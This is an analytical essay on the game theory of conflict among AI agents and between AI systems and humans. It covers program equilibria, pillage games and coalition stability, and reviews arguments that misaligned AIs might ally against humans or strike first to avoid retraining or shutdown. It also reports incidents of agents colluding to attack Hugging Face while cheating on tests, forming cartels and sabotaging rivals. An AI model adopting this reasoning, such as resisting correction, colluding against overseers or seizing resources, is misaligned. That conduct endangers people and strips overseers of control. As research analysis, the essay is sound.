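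A slower shift would be safer. If the drug company's agent still had a 0.6 chance of winning after the shift, waiting could be worth up to 42 and the two could reach a deal. But patience makes even small shifts dangerous. At a discount factor of 0.99, a fall from 0.70 to 0.68 in one round is enough to cause an attack.

Salib and Goldstein describe the same danger between humans and AI systems, which they call the "Thucydides Trap". An AI agent's abilities can change overnight when its owner replaces the model, so its rivals may have reason to strike before the date of the upgrade. Gradual or simultaneous upgrades would weaken this incentive, as would a commitment that bound the upgraded agent, if its rivals could verify it.

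### Humans and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma

Salib and Goldstein model humans and AI systems as two players, each of which can attack or ignore the other. The payoffs are those of the interference game multiplied by 1,000. Each player gets 3,000 if both ignore and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0.

The conflict begins when a company owns an AI system with different goals from the company's. The company loses any computing power the system spends on its own goals, so it wants to retrain the system or shut it down, and the law supports the company. The system can expect this and has a reason to act first. Both sides aim to disempower the other permanently, because an opponent that recovered could counterattack. Legal penalties do little to deter the AI, since it already expects to lose everything. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other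 payoffs would produce a milder game, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

They first consider something close to a non-interference norm, a legal right for AI systems not to be needlessly deleted or given new goals. In their example, humans still make the AI work for them but treat it less harshly, so if the AI obeys, humans get 3,500 and the AI gets 1,500. The AI obeys because it would get only 1,000 by rebelling, and humans keep exploiting it because they would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone.

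This peace is fragile. If a lone attacker could get only 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be too little to divide, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. The rights are also purely a transfer from humans to AI systems, so humans would always have a reason to repeal them.

Salib and Goldstein expect contract and property rights to work better. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to hear the case. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as a vaccine design in exchange for computing time. Each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking, and mutual trade becomes an equilibrium.

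Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, so each side has to trust the other. If trade will bring just over 5,000 in total, a side should choose trade only if it is about 99.9 percent sure that the other won't attack. If trade will bring 10,000, it needs to be only 17 percent sure. Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans grant the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous, to show that they intend to cooperate.

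### Does trade outlast the temptation to attack?

The figure of 1,667 leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just increase the number of trades required. That is true only if the players are extremely patient. With discount factor d, an endless series of trades is worth at most 3/(1 − d), which exceeds the 5,000 from victory only if d is above 0.9994. If each round carries a one in a thousand chance that trade will end, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, so adding rounds cannot make trade worth more than victory. These figures are only illustrative, and a round of trade between whole economies could be worth far more than 3. In general, the gain from each round must exceed (1 − d) times the value of victory, which is 1 percent of that value when d is 0.99.

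The model's treatment of attacks also favors peace. In a three-round example in the paper's appendix, cooperation brings each side 4 a round, or 12 in total, while a lone attacker gets a total of 10 no matter when it attacks. An attacker in the last round therefore forfeits the 8 it has already earned. If it kept that 8, attacking would bring its total to 18, so it would attack. Cooperation could then unravel from the last round backwards, as it does under a rental contract with a fixed end date. The argument is much stronger if neither side can foresee an end to trade.

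It also treats victory as a one-time gain and trade as a continuing income. But a victor that seized the world's computers could keep using them, so victory would also bring a continuing income, and patience would no longer be a reason to prefer trade. Peace would depend on whether the other side supplied something each round that the would-be victor couldn't produce for itself with as few resources.

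Salib and Goldstein think that humans could supply such things for a long time, even to AI systems that are better at every task. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still gains by paying an accountant $300, because she would lose $500 of work by doing them herself. Similarly, an AI system short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers. This works because humans don't need chips to survive. If the AI were short of energy, which humans do need, it would do better to take the energy and let the humans starve.

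A weaker AI agent is in a worse position than humans are, because it runs on the same kind of hardware as the stronger agent. Any processor that runs the weaker agent could run another copy of the stronger one. Comparative advantage protects the weaker agent only if it has something the stronger one can't copy or seize, such as a license or a customer's trust. Otherwise, the stronger agent loses its reason to trade much sooner than Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to lose their reason to trade with humans.

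They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less violence between the two groups, and a randomized trial found that Israelis given a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note, however, that the First World War came just after the first great era of globalization. None of this evidence involves a party that could replace its trading partners with copies of itself.

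Contract rights could even help an AI system stop needing trade, since it could spend its earnings on weapons or self-improvement. Salib and Goldstein would forbid such spending without human oversight and scale penalties to how much closer a violation brought the AI to being ungovernable. They would also have humans invest in defenses, perhaps including a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. These measures seem necessary, but they rely heavily on monitoring and deterrence, which trade was supposed to make less important.

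The courts are similarly limited. They can make a party pay for a vaccine design it has received, but they can't restrain a party strong enough to seize the courts themselves. Without courts, the agents must guard their own trade. Garfinkel and Skaperdas model two agents that can either make a valuable product together, which either could steal, or make a safe but inferior one alone. With m equal to 1, the agents trade only if the safe product is worth no more than half as much as the joint one, because guarding the joint product uses up half of each agent's resources.

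A dispute between two AI agents is in one respect easier to settle than one between humans and AI systems, because human courts can act as a third party instead of belonging to one side. A decisive strike by the freight agent on the drug company's agent does not end the matter if the freight agent's owner has to answer to a court that neither agent can corrupt or disable. This protection lasts only while the court remains stronger than both agents, and the court must know that the strike happened and who was behind it.

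## Commitments that other agents can inspect

Retaliation doesn't deter an agent that will never meet its victim again, or one whose attack leaves nobody able to retaliate. Software agents can also cooperate in a way that people mostly can't. An agent's owner can publish the program that will make the agent's decisions, and other agents can base their own choices on its code.

Suppose the drug company and the freight company share the processor pool for a single day. Each submits a program that will decide whether to interfere, and each program can read the text of the other before it decides. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that both can do well by submitting this one:

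*If the other program is identical to this one, refrain. Otherwise, interfere.*

The texts match, so both programs refrain and each company gets 3. If the freight company submits anything else, the texts differ and the drug company's program interferes. The freight company then gets 1 if its program interferes and 0 if it refrains. Neither company can gain by changing only its own program. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium.

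This argument doesn't depend on the discount factor, so restraint can hold even on the last day of a rental contract, when repeated dealings no longer give a reason for it. But two programs that always interfere are also an equilibrium, so the companies have to coordinate on the better equilibrium.

The companies also have to coordinate on the program's exact wording. In Filan's podcast interview *49* (2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld says that an extra space would break the scheme, as would writing "if the programs differ, interfere; otherwise, refrain". If one company submitted that version and the other submitted the original, both would get 1, even though both meant to cooperate. They could agree on a text beforehand, but this is harder if they write their programs at different times. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that programs with different jobs may need different code.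 For example, the code of an agent that plans delivery routes is unlikely to match that of one that screens molecules.

### Responding to behavior instead of text

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. For example, it could refrain only if it finds a proof, within some length limit, that the other program will refrain too. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs of this kind. Two copies of such a program both refrain if the length limit is high enough, which is surprising because each needs proof that the other will refrain.

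Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, explains why both programs refrain. Roughly, if a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. Here the statement is that both programs refrain. If it had a short enough proof, each program would find the proof and refrain, which would make the statement true. The proof system can establish this from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both refrain. The programs find that proof and refrain. They are also safe from exploitation, since a sound system never proves that a hostile program will refrain.

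This approach requires programs simple enough to prove things about. Even for the short programs that Duclaux and colleagues studied, running the proof search is impractical. They worked out the results mathematically instead, and the results for a few pairings still depend on an open question about proof length. If the other program is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be impossible, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

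Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that needs no proofs:

*With a small probability ε, refrain. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and do what it does.*

When two copies of the program meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on. On each run, the program has a probability ε of refraining without starting another run, so the chain eventually ends. If ε is 1 percent, this takes 100 runs on average. The last program in the chain refrains, and each earlier one makes the same choice as the program it ran, so they all refrain, even if their code differs in spacing or wording.

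An opponent that always interferes gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise. When ε is 1 percent, that averages 1.04, compared with the 3 it would have got by refraining. In the interference game, two copies of this program are an equilibrium as long as ε is at most one third.

The program must be able to run its opponent, and the opponent must not be able to tell a simulation from the real encounter. Otherwise the opponent could refrain in the simulation and interfere in reality. In groups of three or more, each run would usually start at least two others, so the number of simulations could grow forever. Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, so that they all stop at the same depth. Their programs also look further back than Oesterheld's, which matters for punishment because an agent that interferes in a simulation may have struck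 first or may be punishing a third agent.

### Revealing secrets only to agents that can't exploit them

Inspection could also prevent conflicts caused by private information. Each of the two agents in the pool might be too confident of winning a war because it has secretly found a flaw in the other's defenses, but revealing the flaw would let the other agent repair it.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) analyzes a similar case. A country can prove that its army is strong only by admitting inspectors, who would also discover its weak point. Its rival could use that knowledge for a sneak attack. The strong country may therefore refuse inspection even though it could prove its strength, and a rival that thinks the country is probably weak offers too little territory to avoid a war.

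Di Giovanni and Clifton's solution is to let agents disclose information conditionally. Each agent submits a commitment device, such as a program, that reads the others' devices and determines what to reveal and how to act. In the simplest version, a device reveals its owner's private information only to agents that have submitted the agreed device. If every agent has submitted it, they all carry out the agreement. If one agent submits something else, the others punish it and withhold their private information from it.

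The two agents in the pool could use such devices to reveal the flaws they have found after each has committed to an equal division. If the evidence shows the odds are even, each can expect less than half from a destructive war, so both prefer the division. Neither can use the other's secret to get a better deal, because the devices have already fixed what each will do.

Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any feasible outcome, including any efficient one, that gives each player at least what it could get while being punished. With these devices, neither private information nor an inability to make binding promises need cause a war in their model. But the theorem doesn't determine which efficient outcome the agents will choose, so they could still fight over what is fair.

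Letting other agents read an agent's code could expose the secrets it wants to protect. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest that each agent put a copy of itself in a sealed computing environment. The copies could read each other completely, but could report only their devices' decisions. If a copy tried to send out anything another agent's device had withheld, the environment would delete its contents. Both agents would have to trust the environment. Di Giovanni and Clifton also acknowledge that neither current AI systems nor human institutions have the transparency and commitment abilities their model assumes.

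### Commitments as threats

An agent can use the same ability to extort others. Suppose the freight company publishes this program first and can't change it:

*If the other program always refrains, interfere half the time. Otherwise, always interfere.*

The drug company gets 1.5 on average if its program always refrains and at most 1 otherwise, so it gives in. The freight company gets 4. Tennenholtz's general theorem allows outcomes like this because program equilibria can produce much the same range of payoffs as repeated play between patient agents.

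The outcome depends on which company publishes first. If the drug company had first published a program that refrained only with programs that always refrained, the freight company would have got 3 by refraining and 1 by making its threat. Each company therefore has a reason to commit before the other, and readable commitments could cause the conflict they were supposed to prevent. If both companies publish the ultimatum without waiting, neither program meets the other's condition, so both interfere and get 1.

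Even commitments that help everyone who makes them can harm outsiders. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers that promise to match their competitors' prices. No seller can then gain customers by undercutting the rest, so all of them charge the monopoly price.

The narrow version of the norm forbids coercion, and a published ultimatum is at least easier to detect than a private one. But a program that enforces the norm also threatens to harm agents that don't comply, so an agent inspecting it still needs a baseline for what each agent is entitled to in order to tell a sanction from extortion.

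### Is the published program the one that acts?

Suppose the freight company can replace its program with one that interferes but looks the same to the drug company's program. The drug company's program still refrains from interfering, and the freight company gets 5. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always make such undetectable changes, publishing programs adds no new equilibrium outcomes, at least when the players don't choose their programs at random. The only equilibrium outcome left in the interference game is then mutual interference.

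Imperfect inspection can be useful if it reveals enough about behavior. Duclaux and colleagues simulated a prisoner's dilemma with eight hand-written programs, each given a partial clue about which of the eight it was facing. In one set of tests, a program cooperated only if it calculated at least an 80 percent chance that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. When the clues removed 47 percent of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48 percent, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. When the programs required certainty instead, cooperation depended on complete transparency.

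I don't expect real agents to have the same threshold. The list of programs was also fixed, so nobody could add a ninth that imitated a cooperative program to exploit the others.

Today's language-model agents are much harder to inspect than these programs. An owner could publish a model's weights, but nobody can reliably tell by inspecting them what the model will do in a new situation. Written principles are easier to read but don't control the model's behavior the way code controls a simple program. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents negotiated contracts in ordinary language and then broke them when convenient. Telling them not to, or giving them incentives based on repeated dealings, reduced the violations but often lowered utility substantially.

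Another agent could test the model instead of reading it. As Duclaux and colleagues point out, this deters bad behavior only if the model can't distinguish the tests from the real interaction. Even an accurate test applies only to the version tested, and the freight company could install a different model after passing the inspection.

In Tennenholtz's setting, a computer runs exactly the programs that the players submit. The processor pool could partly reproduce this. Its operator could let agents kill jobs or flood the queue only through a short program that each owner publishes and the operator runs. Other agents would then need to understand only that program, not the neural network behind it. This wouldn't cover lies or attacks through other channels, and an operator with so much control could simply block the interference. The main advantage of using programs is that the owners could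 choose their own terms, while the operator would only have to run the programs faithfully.

### Language models in open-source games

Early attempts to have programs read each other's source code went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received their opponents' code. The top three programs ignored it and played randomly.

Language models are much better at reading code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6 percent of the time, and 84.2 percent of the time when random strings replaced the names in the code.

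This is probably accurate enough to make restraint the better choice in the interference game. Suppose each program refrains if it judges the other to be cooperative, and each judgment is wrong 12 percent of the time. Two cooperative programs then get about 2.87 each, while a program that always interferes gets 1.48 against a cooperative one. Restraint remains better at error rates up to about 37 percent. But this calculation assumes that hostile programs are as easy to recognize as friendly ones, and an owner who intends to interfere will try to make its program misleading. The test also didn't measure whether models can tell a program that retaliates from one that never does, since both cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates.

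Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write programs that played against each other. All the agents used the model Kimi K2 but had different instructions. Some had to maximize their payoff, some had to do so without deception or exploitation, and some had to use deception where it helped. Each agent wrote a new program in each of ten stages, after seeing its opponent's previous program and the results. In one game, the programs played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the interference game. In the other, the Coin Game, they moved around a grid collecting colored coins, and a player lost points when its opponent took its coins.

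The other agents exploited the cooperative ones, but only moderately. Agents with deceptive instructions used the most exploitative tactics, yet they didn't do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which types would spread if successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population was stable, and so was an all-deceptive one. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximizers took over.

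These results are only partly about inspection. The programs analyzed their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterward, as the agents came to rely on past play. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple reciprocal strategies, which can sustain cooperation even when agents can't read each other's code. Because the agents met repeatedly, the experiment doesn't show that they would have cooperated in a single encounter.

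Glass's own tournament tests single encounters more directly, using strategies written in plain language. One player has 60 units and, after reading the other player's strategy, either shares them equally or keeps them all. Claude Opus 4.6 decided what each of nine strategies would do in every pairing. "Mirror", which shares with exactly those strategies that would share with it, scored highest, at 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1 and always keeping scored 40.4. When two other models checked the 81 decisions, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 and Claude Fable 5 with 78.

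When Mirror meets a copy of itself, its rule is satisfied whether both copies share or both take. Claude, acting as judge, chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the judge rather than the strategy. Claude had no stake in the result, and no player could depart from its published strategy. Two agents in a processor pool would each have to interpret the other's commitment for themselves, and each would gain by breaking its own commitment if it could avoid being caught.

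## Coalitions, and who the norm protects

Two agents that share a pool can either fight or leave each other alone. Once a third joins, two can leave each other alone and take from the third. Suppose the pool has grown to twelve processors. The drug company's agent, the freight company's agent and a bank's fraud-detection agent hold four each, and each needs six to run its job. Any two could take the third agent's four processors and split them, leaving them with six each.

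The victim then has nothing left to retaliate with. Restraint between the two robbers can last indefinitely, but it protects only them.

### Fear of being next

In *Pillage and property*, Jordan (2006) studied robbery of this kind as a model of Hobbes's state of nature. In a "pillage game", any group can rob any less powerful group without spending resources or risking failure. In the version economists have studied most, a group's power is its members' total wealth. This is a reasonable first approximation for software agents, which can use processors for attack and defense as well as for work.

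When three agents have four processors each, any two can use their combined eight to rob the third of its four. Each robber then has six, and they stop because neither is stronger than the other.

Suppose the drug company's agent has six processors and the other two have three each. It could rob the freight agent, which would give it nine, and then rob the bank's agent too. If the bank's agent sees this coming, it should help defend the freight agent. Together the two defenders have six processors, which is enough to stop an attacker with six. The bank's agent would be protecting itself, so it doesn't need to care about the freight agent.

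The same fear prevents an alliance between the strong agent and one of the weak ones. If they robbed the other weak agent and the strong one kept any of the loot, it would have more than half of the pool and could rob its partner next. If it kept none, it would gain nothing from the robbery.

Without such expectations, no division that gives wealth to three or more agents is safe. *Spatial Pillage Game* (Jung, 2008) gives a short proof. An agent with less than half of the wealth is weaker than all the others combined, and an agent with more than half can rob everyone else. So a division is safe from every group only if one agent has everything or two agents have half each.

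Jordan therefore looked for a *stable set* of divisions, meaning one where no robbery leads from one division in the set to another, and some robbery leads into the set from every division outside it. Jordan proved that there is exactly one such set when wealth is power. It contains every division in which each agent has nothing, everything, a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, so it includes equal quarters but not equal thirds.

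For example, if four agents have four processors each and two of them rob a third, the shares become six, six, four and zero. Either robber can then take the fourth agent's processors alone, giving it ten, and go on to rob its partner. An agent that expects to be robbed this way won't join the first robbery. With five equal agents, however, four can rob the fifth and then stop, because each now holds a quarter of the total, as in the four-agent case. This pattern depends on all the agents knowing each other's exact strength, so it doesn't mean that real pools are safer with four agents than with five.

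### When the fear stops working

Weak agents are much less safe if bystanders stay out of fights. In Jordan's analysis, bystanders take sides based on the final outcome they expect. Dutta and Vohra (2017), in *Rational expectations and farsighted stability*, instead assume that only the robbers and their immediate victims affect whether a robbery succeeds. The agent with six processors can then rob the other two one at a time. Under the standard definition of stability for players who look ahead, the only stable divisions are then those in which one agent has everything or two have half each.

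Trust between robbers also endangers the other agents. In the four-agent case, Dutta and Vohra show that a second pattern of expectations can be consistent. In it, two agents rob one of the others, split the gain equally, do the same to the last and stop with eight processors each. Each robber must expect its partner to keep to the joint plan even when the partner could take everything for itself. Dutta and Vohra's stricter definition excludes the pattern for this reason, which makes equal quarters stable again.

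A binding commitment would remove the robbers' worry. In the pool with shares of six, three and three, the strong agent could publish a program that can never attack its partner, and the two could then rob the third safely.

The results also depend on what determines power. Rowat and Kerber (2014), in *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games*, describe a "strength in numbers" version in which each member adds a fixed amount to its group's power. If that amount is large enough, the bigger group always wins, and wealth matters only when groups are the same size. With three agents, the stable set then contains only divisions in which two agents hold half the wealth each and the third has nothing. If strength among AI agents depends mainly on how many there are, an owner that can afford more copies could decide which agents have their resources taken.

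### The case for an alliance against humans

The essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that humans would fail if they tried to control powerful AI systems by playing them off against one another. Some people hope this would work because systems that don't share human goals probably don't share each other's either, so each might help humans restrain the rest.

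The argument requires only that the AI systems do better by dividing what humans own among themselves than by sharing it with humans. They don't have to like or even trust one another very much. Each additional party to a deal needs a share, so the strong have a reason to keep the number of parties small. The essay compares the AI systems to rival colonial powers, which fought each other for generations and still cooperated in exploiting the people they colonized.

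It attributes such alliances mainly to communication. If a member of a small tribe offers to help one colonial power trap another, the two powers will talk many times before the next meeting with the tribe. Each can use the tribe's offer as a bargaining chip, and the rival can make a better offer, without the tribe getting a chance to respond. AI systems could similarly exchange many proposals while a human is still reading the first.

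AI systems might also be able to make deals that humans can't join. For example, they could build a successor that pursues a weighted mixture of all their goals and then hand it their resources. Humans couldn't check whether the successor gave human goals any weight. According to the essay, such methods are plausible, but better communication alone would be enough.

Bargaining doesn't necessarily protect weaker parties. Fearon's argument that both sides prefer some settlement to war still applies, but the terms depend on what each side could get by fighting. If AI systems come to lose less by fighting while humans have less to offer them, humans may have to accept very little.

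One reader of the essay objected that AI systems partly aligned with humans would form a coalition around human interests, since those are what they would naturally agree on. Other AI systems might unite only in response, as the Axis powers did in the Second World War. The objection is serious if many AI systems care about humans at least somewhat, but the essay is about a world in which none do.

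### The case for sparing the weak

Matthew Barnett reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that AI systems with very different goals could still do well under a common legal system. An AI that wanted only paperclips could take a job and spend its wages on paperclips. A violent takeover might fail, and each ally it required would raise the chance that someone exposed the plan. Taking human property would also weaken the legal order that AI systems rely on to make long-term plans.

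Barnett also argues that AI systems will become obsolete as better ones appear. A system that helps rob weaker agents sets a precedent that stronger agents could later use against it. People have a similar reason to protect the property of the elderly, because they expect to be old themselves.

We can write this as a condition. Suppose that joining a robbery would bring an agent G now, and that it expects to become obsolete after T rounds, when its own property will be worth L. Let p be the amount by which its taking part raises the chance that somebody robs it then, and let d be the discount factor. The agent should refuse to join if

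p × L × dᵀ > G

If G is 10, L is 50 and d is 0.99, an agent that will be obsolete in ten rounds should refuse to join the robbery if joining raises its own risk of being robbed later by more than 22 percentage points. If it will be obsolete in a hundred rounds, the threshold is 55 percentage points. If it expects to stay strong for more than 160 rounds, it should join even if this makes it certain that it will be robbed later.

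### What divides the two arguments

Barnett's argument is strongest when new models quickly replace old ones, as they do now. It has no force for an agent that expects to stay dominant, and little for one that can spend all its resources before it becomes obsolete or leave them to a successor with the same goal.

Barnett and the essay also differ over whether the weak have anything to trade. The essay treats humans mainly as owners of things that AI systems want. Barnett, like Salib and Goldstein, expects trade to be worth more than conquest for a long time. Barnett adds that if humans become economically unimportant, they will also stop being an obstacle, just as hunter-gatherers rarely obstruct anyone's plans today. But the comfortable retirement Barnett envisions for humans depends on their keeping a lot of capital. They would then be both rich and weak, so AI systems would have more to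 gain from robbing them than anyone has from robbing most hunter-gatherers.

A trade can make a weak party weaker. *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (Jordan, 2009) gives the example of land reform that would raise total output. The landowners would accept the reform if the new owners compensated them, but they block it because they may no longer have the power to demand payment once they have given up the land. The bank's agent could be in the same position if the freight agent offered to buy its processors and pay next month.

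The hardest question is whether later agents would follow a precedent. They will do what benefits them at the time, and they have no automatic reason to care what earlier agents did. They would have a reason if each generation followed a rule of sparing the agents that had spared their predecessors and robbing those that hadn't. But agents would need reliable records to follow this rule, and a generation that expected to be the last would have no reason to follow it.

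Even a binding precedent might not cover humans. AI systems could adopt the rule "never rob an obsolete AI", which would protect them equally well once they became obsolete and still allow them to rob people. When a thousand agents are planning a robbery, one agent's refusal hardly changes the precedent, so p is close to zero for each of them.

Barnett replies to such doubts by pointing to history. People adopted contracts and property because these institutions worked, not because they were born respecting them. Critics answer that the institutions work because almost everybody also dislikes breaking rules and will punish those who do. The institutions might not survive among agents that calculate every time whether breaking a rule would benefit them, especially if the police and judges do the same.

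Barnett's argument seems more convincing as a reason for AI agents to spare one another than as a reason to spare humans. But the pillage games also show a weakness in the alliance argument. Fast communication helps the strong to reach a deal but doesn't make them keep it. Unless they can bind one another, the weaker members of the alliance have to worry that they may be robbed after the humans.

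### Ganging up on the strongest

Coalitions can also protect the weak. Dutta and Vohra discuss an example based on a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues. Four agents have strengths of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and any group with more than half of the total strength can expel the rest. The winners divide everything in proportion to their strength, so each agent prefers the weakest winning group that includes it. The three weakest agents have a combined strength of 12 out of 20, so they can expel the strongest, and each gets at least as large a share by doing so as by joining it.

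The three survivors then leave one another alone. The agents with strengths of 4 and 6 could expel the one with 2, but the agent with 6 would then expel the one with 4, so the agent with 4 won't take part. This restraint is stable and requires no goodwill. However, it begins with the expulsion of the agent with strength 8, which may have done nothing wrong.

In a December 2025 talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that competition among many AI systems would often favor such coalitions. When a species becomes very common, other species benefit more from specializing in exploiting or resisting it, which is one reason no single kind of plankton has taken over the ocean. Similarly, agents that cooperate and punish cheats can defeat stronger agents that act alone. Millidge thinks that human values such as friendship and fairness arose partly in this way, and that AI societies might develop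 similar values.

Millidge points out that there is a big gap between being "more powerful than anybody" and being "more powerful than everybody". The agent with strength 8 is more powerful than any other agent but not than all of them together. *Pillage games with multiple stable sets* (Mackenzie, Kerber and Rowat, 2015) gives an example of an agent that is more powerful than everybody. It can take everything from three weaker agents except at four particular divisions of wealth, where their combined strength just matches its own. The example was built to settle a mathematical question, but it also shows that a coalition of the weak can do little if its strength falls even slightly short.

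Besides roughly equal power, Millidge's argument requires that agents can gain by cooperating, can communicate well and can remember how others have behaved. AI systems could be better than people at communicating and remembering. But they might also be able to merge their minds and goals, and Millidge accepts that joining the largest merged mind could become so attractive that only one mind is left.

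A coalition against a would-be tyrant also has no particular reason to include humans. One commenter on the talk compared such coalitions to corporations, which can have reputations and keep agreements with one another in a world without people. Millidge suggests making as many AI systems as possible share human values, and connecting human brains to computers so people can take part. Either would give humans a place in the coalition, but the second relies on technology that is far from ready.

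### Tolerance as a membership rule

Carlsmith argues from ethics rather than strength. In his view, liberal societies require their members to respect certain boundaries and deal with each other cooperatively, even if they want different things. By this standard, an AI system could be excluded for trying to kill or rob others, but not just for having strange goals. He would plausibly give some AI systems with different values a say in the future, if they matter morally and already share the world with us.

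If the norm protected only agents with acceptable goals, every disagreement about values could become an excuse for robbery. Carlsmith is also reluctant to make consciousness the test for protection, partly because people understand it so poorly. He tentatively suggests considering how sophisticated an agent is and whether it would have been a good partner for cooperation in other circumstances. The second criterion would protect agents that are currently too weak to bargain.

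He also sees practical advantages in tolerance. Many European scientists, some of them German, worked on the American atomic bomb rather than for the Nazis, and he suspects that how each side treated people was an important reason. A coalition that treats its members well can attract more of them. But he acknowledges that the practical case for tolerance depends largely on agents having broadly comparable power. He thinks this may be true of humans and AI systems during important stages of AI development, and that humans could use those stages to offer AI systems a fair arrangement they have reason to support. Tolerance can't replace defense, though, because some agents won't return it.

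### Cooperation against an outsider

In August 2026, OpenAI researchers reported that a group of the company's agents had worked together to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), the agents were taking cybersecurity tests and wanted the answers. They coordinated in ways that nobody had intended, shared what they learned and began to call themselves a "swarm". Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it.

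The agents helped one another and harmed an outsider. A norm that protected only members would allow this. No evidence has emerged that any agent tried to report or stop the others. In Jordan's model, the weak are safe only if bystanders intervene, but in this case the bystanders joined the attack.

All the agents in the incident wanted the same test answers, so it doesn't test a norm among agents with different goals. Anderson notes that the agents that found the group had probably already started looking for ways to cheat, so the group may not have corrupted agents that would otherwise have behaved well. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for these tests and was using models with weaker safeguards against cyberattacks. The company believes training agents to work under the direction of other agents made them more willing to follow the group.

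A small difference in goals can have the opposite effect. Anderson describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents had to convert the same codebase into different programming languages. They often tried to shut one another down, and some resorted to sabotage.

Competing agents can also reach a truce at other people's expense. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing vending businesses, Claude models have formed illegal cartels. Rivals in a cartel agree to limit competition, and their customers pay more as a result. The narrow norm would not forbid this, because the sellers don't attack, rob or coerce anyone.

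### The norm and the authority to stop an agent

A broad norm would also protect agents from the people responsible for them. If the drug company pauses, retrains or shuts down its agent, the agent has fewer options than if the company had done nothing. The exception for enforcement isn't enough, because it covers only violations, and an owner may need to stop an agent that has broken no rule, for example because the instructions were wrong or the agent seems to have learned the wrong goal.

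Applying the norm only to what agents do to one another doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the drug company's agent discovers that the freight agent is hiding failed deliveries from its owner. If the drug company's agent reports this, the freight company will probably shut its own agent down, so the broad norm would forbid the report. Agents that followed the norm perfectly would never report one another, so people could not use one AI system to monitor another.

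The narrow norm can avoid this conflict if the entitlement baseline includes the owner's authority. An agent is then not entitled to keep running after its owner decides to stop it, and another agent may report it without violating the norm. Each owner should have this authority only over its own agents. If the freight company could shut down the drug company's agent, it could use that power in their dispute over processors. A platform operator or court could stop any agent, but only on grounds set out beforehand.

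Including human authority in the norm makes it safer for people but gives the least trustworthy agents less reason to keep it voluntarily. An agent whose goal differs from its owner's gains little from its rivals' restraint if its owner is about to replace that goal. It may do better to join other agents in resisting correction.

People may have authority over each agent without having authority over the group. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents can each be *corrigible*, meaning willing to let people correct or stop them, and still not be corrigible as a group. For example, one agent might stop when told to, while a second agent that needs its output starts a new copy of it. The second agent would also have stopped if told to. A workable rule would have to forbid agents from disobeying their own stop orders and from undoing those given to other agents.

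Anderson warns that agents trained to resist manipulation by other agents may hold on to their current goals more firmly, which would make them harder for people to correct. But an agent that gives up its task too easily might abandon it to join a group like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

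## What AI agents do when a shared rule is not enforced

In spring 2026, the company Emergence AI put ten AI agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. It told them that theft, violence and arson were crimes but gave them tools to commit all three. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) mainly examines how agents behave over weeks instead of minutes, but the towns also show how far a shared rule restrains agents when breaking it brings no automatic penalty.

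### A town with laws but little punishment

Each town had more than 40 locations, and each agent had more than 120 tools. An agent steadily lost energy and died if it ran out. Recharging cost credits, and every agent started with only three. An agent could earn more by presenting its achievements at regular contests, where the agents voted on the winner. It could also ask other agents for credits or steal them. A theft took all the victim's credits, up to ten, and the victim knew who the thief was. Arson emptied a building for four hours.

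Punishment depended on the agents themselves. A victim could file a complaint at the police station, and the town could sanction or delete an offender if 70 percent of the agents agreed. *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's announcement of the results, describes an agent called Mira casting the deciding vote for its own removal. But an offender could easily go unpunished. The most violent town recorded 683 crimes and still had all ten of its original agents at the end, so its agents can't have deleted anyone.

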